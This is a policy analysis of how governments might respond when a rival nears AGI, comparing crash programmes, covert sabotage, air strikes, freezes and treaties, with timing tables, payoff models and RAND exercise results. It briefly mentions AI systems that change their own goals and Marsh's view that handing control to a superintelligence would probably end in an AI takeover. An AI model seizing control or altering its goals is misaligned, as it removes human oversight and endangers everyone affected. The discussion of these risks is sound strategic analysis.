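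Such calls could make an agreement easier by persuading governments that loss of control is a real danger, but they cannot replace one. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, and the leaders of two American companies cannot make promises on behalf of Chinese companies. Their commercial interests are also a reason for suspicion, since rules that slowed everyone would help their companies keep their advantage.

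That suspicion came up at a forum in Hong Kong, where Chinese experts rejected the American executives' calls. DonanımHaber reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not powerful people with interests of their own. He favoured safety standards and mandatory incident reporting like those in civil aviation. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else.

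The Chinese experts did not dismiss the danger, however. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to improve itself. Gao wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. His proposal is closer to a pause triggered by tests than to a general slowdown. The speakers were advisers and academics, not negotiators for Beijing. But if China's government took the same view, American negotiators might get further by proposing limits on self-improving AI than by asking China to slow down.

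## Which responses remain possible as the rival gets closer?

A limit on self-improving AI would take months to negotiate, even if Washington and Beijing both wanted one. Crash programmes and attacks also take time, and all three responses depend on work a government must do before the crisis. The table's estimates come from past cases or published research, while its assumptions are rough guesses because no government is known to have tried any of these measures against an AGI programme.

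| Response | Time needed | What must already be in place | Main way it fails | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme with existing chips | 3 to 6 months to organise, then 100 days for a large training run (assumptions) | Emergency orders, terms for paying companies, vetted staff | The rival finishes before the work speeds up | Yes, but a rival that sped up in response may not slow down |
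| Crash programme with new data centres | Usually 16 months or more (estimate) | Chips and power | Construction finishes too late | Partly, since the sites have other uses |
| Covert sabotage | Months to get into the rival's systems, then days (assumptions) | Access to those systems | The rival repairs the damage or finds the culprit | No |
| Air strikes | About 8 months to plan, as in 1963 (estimate), then days (assumption) | A reliable list of targets | The weights survive elsewhere, or a wider war begins | No |
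| Short freeze | 14 weeks from the first formal talks, as with Iran (estimate) | A draft text, a list of data centres, inspectors both sides accept | The leader refuses or finishes in secret | Yes, within weeks |
| Detailed treaty | 20 months to 6 years for talks, and up to 5 years to develop some checks (estimates) | A chip registry and tested monitoring devices | The rival reaches AGI during the talks | Yes, by withdrawing |

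The 14 weeks include six weeks of negotiating the interim nuclear deal and the eight weeks it then took to come into effect, but not the secret talks that had begun the year before.

### From 24 months to one

Suppose the state is seven months behind its rival, the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. An attack would destroy half of the rival's chips, and the rival would need 16 months to replace them.

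| Rival's remaining time | Speed-up a crash programme needs | Delay from an attack | What negotiators could finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 8 months | A freeze, and perhaps a treaty |
| 12 months | 1.8 to 2.2 times | 8 months | A freeze, with treaty talks to follow |
| 6 months | 3.3 times if organising takes 3 months; impossible if it takes 6 | 6 months | A freeze, if officials have prepared it |
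| 1 month | Impossible | 1 month | At most an emergency pause |

If the rival is 24 months from AGI, the state has time for almost any response. A crash programme could even open some new data centres. A treaty negotiated as quickly as the final deal with Iran would be ready in month 20, although some of the devices needed to monitor it would not be ready by then. An attack is hardest to justify this early, because the state has the least evidence that its rival will succeed and the most time to try other responses.

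When the rival is 12 months from AGI, new data centres would usually be finished too late, so a crash programme would have to rely on chips that companies already own. Negotiators could no longer expect to finish a detailed treaty, but they could agree a freeze first and work on the treaty during the freeze.

When the rival is six months from AGI, a crash programme is close to hopeless. If organising it takes three months and the training run takes another 100 days, the state finishes about a week after its rival, even if it needs no further research. A freeze that took 14 weeks to arrange would stop the rival about 12 weeks short of AGI, but if officials first had to decide which data centres to include, they would probably use up those 12 weeks.

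When the rival is one month from AGI, an attack has to destroy about 90 per cent of its chips to delay it by nine months. A month is probably also too short to negotiate an agreement from scratch. The final round of the nuclear test ban talks took only 11 days, but it followed almost five years of negotiation. If the two governments already had a text and inspectors ready, they might manage to cut the power to a few large sites. Otherwise the state that is behind can only ask its rival to stop.

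### Is negotiation always available, and is force the last resort?

A government can always offer to negotiate, but a rival close to AGI may have little reason to accept.

Some analysts would refuse a deal however far the rival was from AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin by observing that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it. That could also be a reason to limit AI, since each state has as much to fear from the other's AI as to gain from its own. But a government that shared Dodge and Hochberg's view would not negotiate even if it had plenty of time.

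Stokes lists bombing last, and MAIM puts it near the top of its ladder of threats, because it is so dangerous. That order doesn't mean bombing will still work when everything else has failed, since an attack gains less time the closer the rival is to AGI. If a rival is six months from AGI and a government spends five months on the lower steps without slowing it down, destroying half of the rival's chips would then gain one month, instead of the six it would have gained at the start.

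A cautious government that escalates gradually may therefore resort to bombing only when it achieves least, but bombing early would mean starting a war before trying safer measures. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

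Some measures remain useful even after the rival has AGI, so they would be the state's last options. The state can try to copy the system, protect its nuclear forces and negotiate over how the rival will use its advantage. All three work better if the state has prepared for them.

### How the responses affect one another

A state could attack its rival to gain time for a crash programme. Suppose the rival is 6 months from AGI and the state is 13 months away. A crash programme that took 6 months to organise and then doubled the state's pace would finish in month 9½, which is too late. Destroying half of the rival's chips would delay the rival until month 12, but without a crash programme the state would still finish a month later. If the state did both, it would finish two and a half months before the rival. But if the rival retaliated by destroying half of the state's chips, the crash programme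 would not finish until month 16, and the rival would finish first.

A crash programme also changes what each side can expect if talks fail. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh argues that this could make a deal more or less likely. A stronger American position might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate. But if both governments already wanted a deal, making the race safer for the United States could leave it with no reason to sign one.

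Suppose a deal would be worth a total of 10 to the United States and China, while without one the United States expects 5 and China expects 3. They would gain a total of 2 by agreeing.

| Effect of an American crash programme | US without a deal | China without a deal | Joint gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Helps the United States as much as it harms China | 6 | 2 | 2 |
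| Helps the United States more than it harms China | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes the race more dangerous for both | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row the United States can demand better terms, but a deal is no easier to reach. In the last row a deal becomes more valuable only because the alternative has become worse. A government that sped up for this reason would be taking a serious risk, since its rival might attack or speed up too.

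Threats also have mixed effects. A rival that fears sabotage might agree to inspections, or it might hide its work. It could copy its weights to other sites within hours and restrict what its researchers publish within days, although Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it could not easily move its largest data centres underground. A threat made two years ahead would also give the rival time to spread out its chips. Global Times said public discussion of American strikes showed that containment of China's technology had slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force". A Chinese reader who accepted that view would probably prefer better-protected data centres to American inspectors.

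Tools for checking an agreement leave a government with more choices later. Marsh recommends that the United States start a registry of AI chips now, using its intelligence agencies abroad and its legal powers at home. Waiting would make the job harder, because there will be more chips to find and China will make more of them itself. A crash programme could use the American part of the registry to identify chips to pool, and inspectors could use the Chinese part to decide where to start. The air force could also use the Chinese part as a list of targets, so China might not believe that the United States had compiled it for inspections.

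### What players did in RAND's exercises

Predd and colleagues tested how people might choose among such measures in a crisis. In their Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for direct government support. The players, led by someone playing the national security adviser, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action to the president. RAND ran the scenario six times.

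Players first wanted to know whether China could really finish in a year and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American work, but both would mostly take effect after the scenario's 12 months. Players also suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, which could happen sooner but would increase the damage from a theft.

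Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to favour speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks the company has built a useful office assistant will see less urgency than someone who thinks it has built an automated weapons researcher.

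All of the players were advising an American president, so the exercise gives little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to their choices. The sessions were also short. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of such simulations. Girven says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events, and even hundreds could show only how people reason when their mistakes have no real consequences.

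### RAND's reports on the debate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) address the same disagreement about first-mover advantage and safety in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted a mathematically neutral model that people on both sides could use. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B for adopting the technology later.

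Suppose winning is worth 10 to each country (A) and losing is worth 4 (B). If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 7. A country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of winning and can expect 8.8, while the other can expect 5.2. If an accelerating country builds AGI, the outcome is worth c less to both countries, because that AGI is more dangerous. These invented numbers produce three different games, depending on the size of c.

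| Extra danger from haste (c) | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | Accelerate whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| From 2.25 to 9 | Match what the other does | Trust dilemma |
| Above 9 | Keep the baseline pace | No reason to race |

If c is 1, for example, both countries accelerate and get 6 each, although both would get 7 if they kept the baseline pace. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived dangers outweigh the first-mover advantage, although countries may still race. They conclude that incentives will favour racing until both countries recognise the risks, know that the other does too, and have a way to coordinate.

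The model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. In Two Moonshots, even Americans who had heard the same briefing disagreed about the facts and the risks. The model also leaves out attacks, so it can compare racing with restraint but can't compare either with a preventive attack.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to narrow the dispute. They argue that people will need a world in which they keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that building it requires enough stability among competing states. On this view, people who want safety also have to care about the balance of power, and those who want security about losing control of AI. Both camps therefore have a reason to support preparations such as better monitoring, but a president with six months left could not work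 out from this argument what to do.

### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts strategies by who controls AGI development and whether states have agreed to slow it down. Marsh ranks Plan A well above Plan B, and both above Plans C and D. However, Marsh thinks C or D is the most likely to happen and A the least likely.

| Plan | Who controls development | How it handles the approach to AGI |
|---|---|---|
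| A | States bound by an agreement, chiefly the United States and China | They slow down and check each other's work |
| B | The US government, working with willing companies | It builds a lead of at least a year, spends it on safety research and sabotages rivals that will not cooperate |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about safety | They gather computing power quickly to gain time for safety work later |
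| D | Companies racing one another | The leading company is unconcerned, and a few employees work on the risks |

Plan B needs a longer lead than the seven months the United States has had on average, so it would probably require a crash programme, sabotage or both before the safety research could begin. Marsh also sees no good way to end Plan B. The United States could impose its will on China, hand control to an AI that might be unsafe, provoke an attack or seek a late agreement that would be harder to verify.

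The four phases in the CNAS report describe how close each state is to AGI rather than who controls the work, and the phase limits which plans are still feasible. Governments would have to prepare Plan A while both states were pursuing AGI, because chip registries and monitoring devices take years to set up. By the time one state was on the cusp of AGI, they might be able to offer only a freeze. Plan B's sabotage of rivals could begin in either phase.

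CNAS and Marsh both want Washington to track AI progress and start talks with China before a crisis. Marsh proposes adding specialists to the White House and the Commerce Department, and creating a joint committee of Congress with the power to summon laboratory leaders. He suggests starting the talks with a limited agreement that makes AI progress more transparent and lets each country verify the other's large data centres.

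Marsh would also prepare equipment that limits data centres to running approved models, so that companies could keep serving customers while training stopped. Installing and checking it would take a few thousand trained people. If it worked, it would remove one of the companies' main objections to a freeze, the loss of income.

CNAS wants to keep American resources and technology from helping China develop AI, but the AI Futures Project's staff disagree among themselves about export controls on chips. The controls could help the United States in a race, but they could also encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to check. In case its strategy fails, CNAS also recommends ways to cushion AGI's effects on society, which would be useful whichever country built AGI.

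### Which assumptions change the ranking?

Ranking the responses requires weighing each one's chance of working against the harm it would do if the government was wrong. With six months left, a prepared freeze ranks first, a crash programme second and an attack third. An attack would probably gain more time than a crash programme, but it could start a nuclear war.

| Changed assumption | Order with six months left |
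|---|---|
| AGI changes the balance of power slowly | Resilience, freeze, crash programme, attack |
| Intelligence is poor | Freeze, crash programme, attack |
| A third state is close behind the rival | A freeze with all three states, crash programme, a freeze with the rival alone, attack |
| The United States is ahead | Freeze, resilience, crash programme, attack |

If AGI takes years to affect armed forces, the deadline matters much less. Two Perry World House papers bear on this. *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could cause a strategic surprise only once it was part of military capabilities. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* expects AGI's most plausible advantage to be in cyber operations, but notes that no cyberattack has yet disabled an enemy's society as a whole, even in the war in Ukraine. In the invented game above, raising B from 4 to 8 would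 lower both thresholds for c by two-thirds, so a smaller danger would justify restraint. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy would then be a better investment than any of the three responses. Economic losses might still last, and another RAND report examines when an early lead in AGI brings lasting dominance and when it brings only temporary gains.

Poor intelligence leaves the order unchanged but widens the gap between the freeze and the attack. Suppose an agency reports that the rival is six months away, when it is equally likely to be one month or 24 months away. An attack on half the rival's chips would gain either one month or eight, and could start a war in both cases. A crash programme might succeed if the rival is 24 months away but would fail if it is one month away. A freeze, if the rival accepted it, would stop the rival's training in both cases and would be easy to end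 if the alarm proved false. But inspectors would also have less information about where to look. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AGI might turn into superintelligence before people recognised what was happening. The offer of a freeze could then come too late.

A third state close behind makes an attack on the leader much less useful. Suppose the rival is 6 months from AGI, a third state is 8 months away and the state deciding what to do is 13 months away. Destroying half of the rival's chips would delay it until month 12, but the third state would finish in month 8. A three-month freeze between the state and its rival would be worse for both, because by then the third state would be five months from AGI and ahead of them both.

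If the close competitor is another company in the leader's own country, a deal may still work, because one government can bind both companies. A preventive attack would have to hit both, which matters most for China because it would face several leading American developers.

With the United States ahead, China would have to choose among the three responses. It has fewer chips for a crash programme than the United States, and it would have to destroy more data centres in an attack than the United States would if the positions were reversed. A freeze would suit China best, but the American government has shown no wish to give up its lead. Protecting its nuclear forces would therefore matter more to China. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive even if an early superintelligence tried to disable them.

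If the United States were the leader instead, Marsh says it could race on to superintelligence and hand control to it, sabotage the countries behind, or make a deal with them. He thinks handing over control would probably end in an AI takeover, and that sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and might cause a world war. While still well ahead, the United States could offer a deal and make a small concession without losing its lead. Six months from AGI, it would have more to lose by stopping, and China would have less time to decide whether to believe the offer.

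An attack would be the best response only if several demanding conditions all held. The rival would have to refuse every serious offer, and AGI would have to become decisive almost at once. The attacker would have to know which sites mattered and be able to destroy nearly all of them. It would also have to believe that losing the race was worse than the risk of nuclear war.
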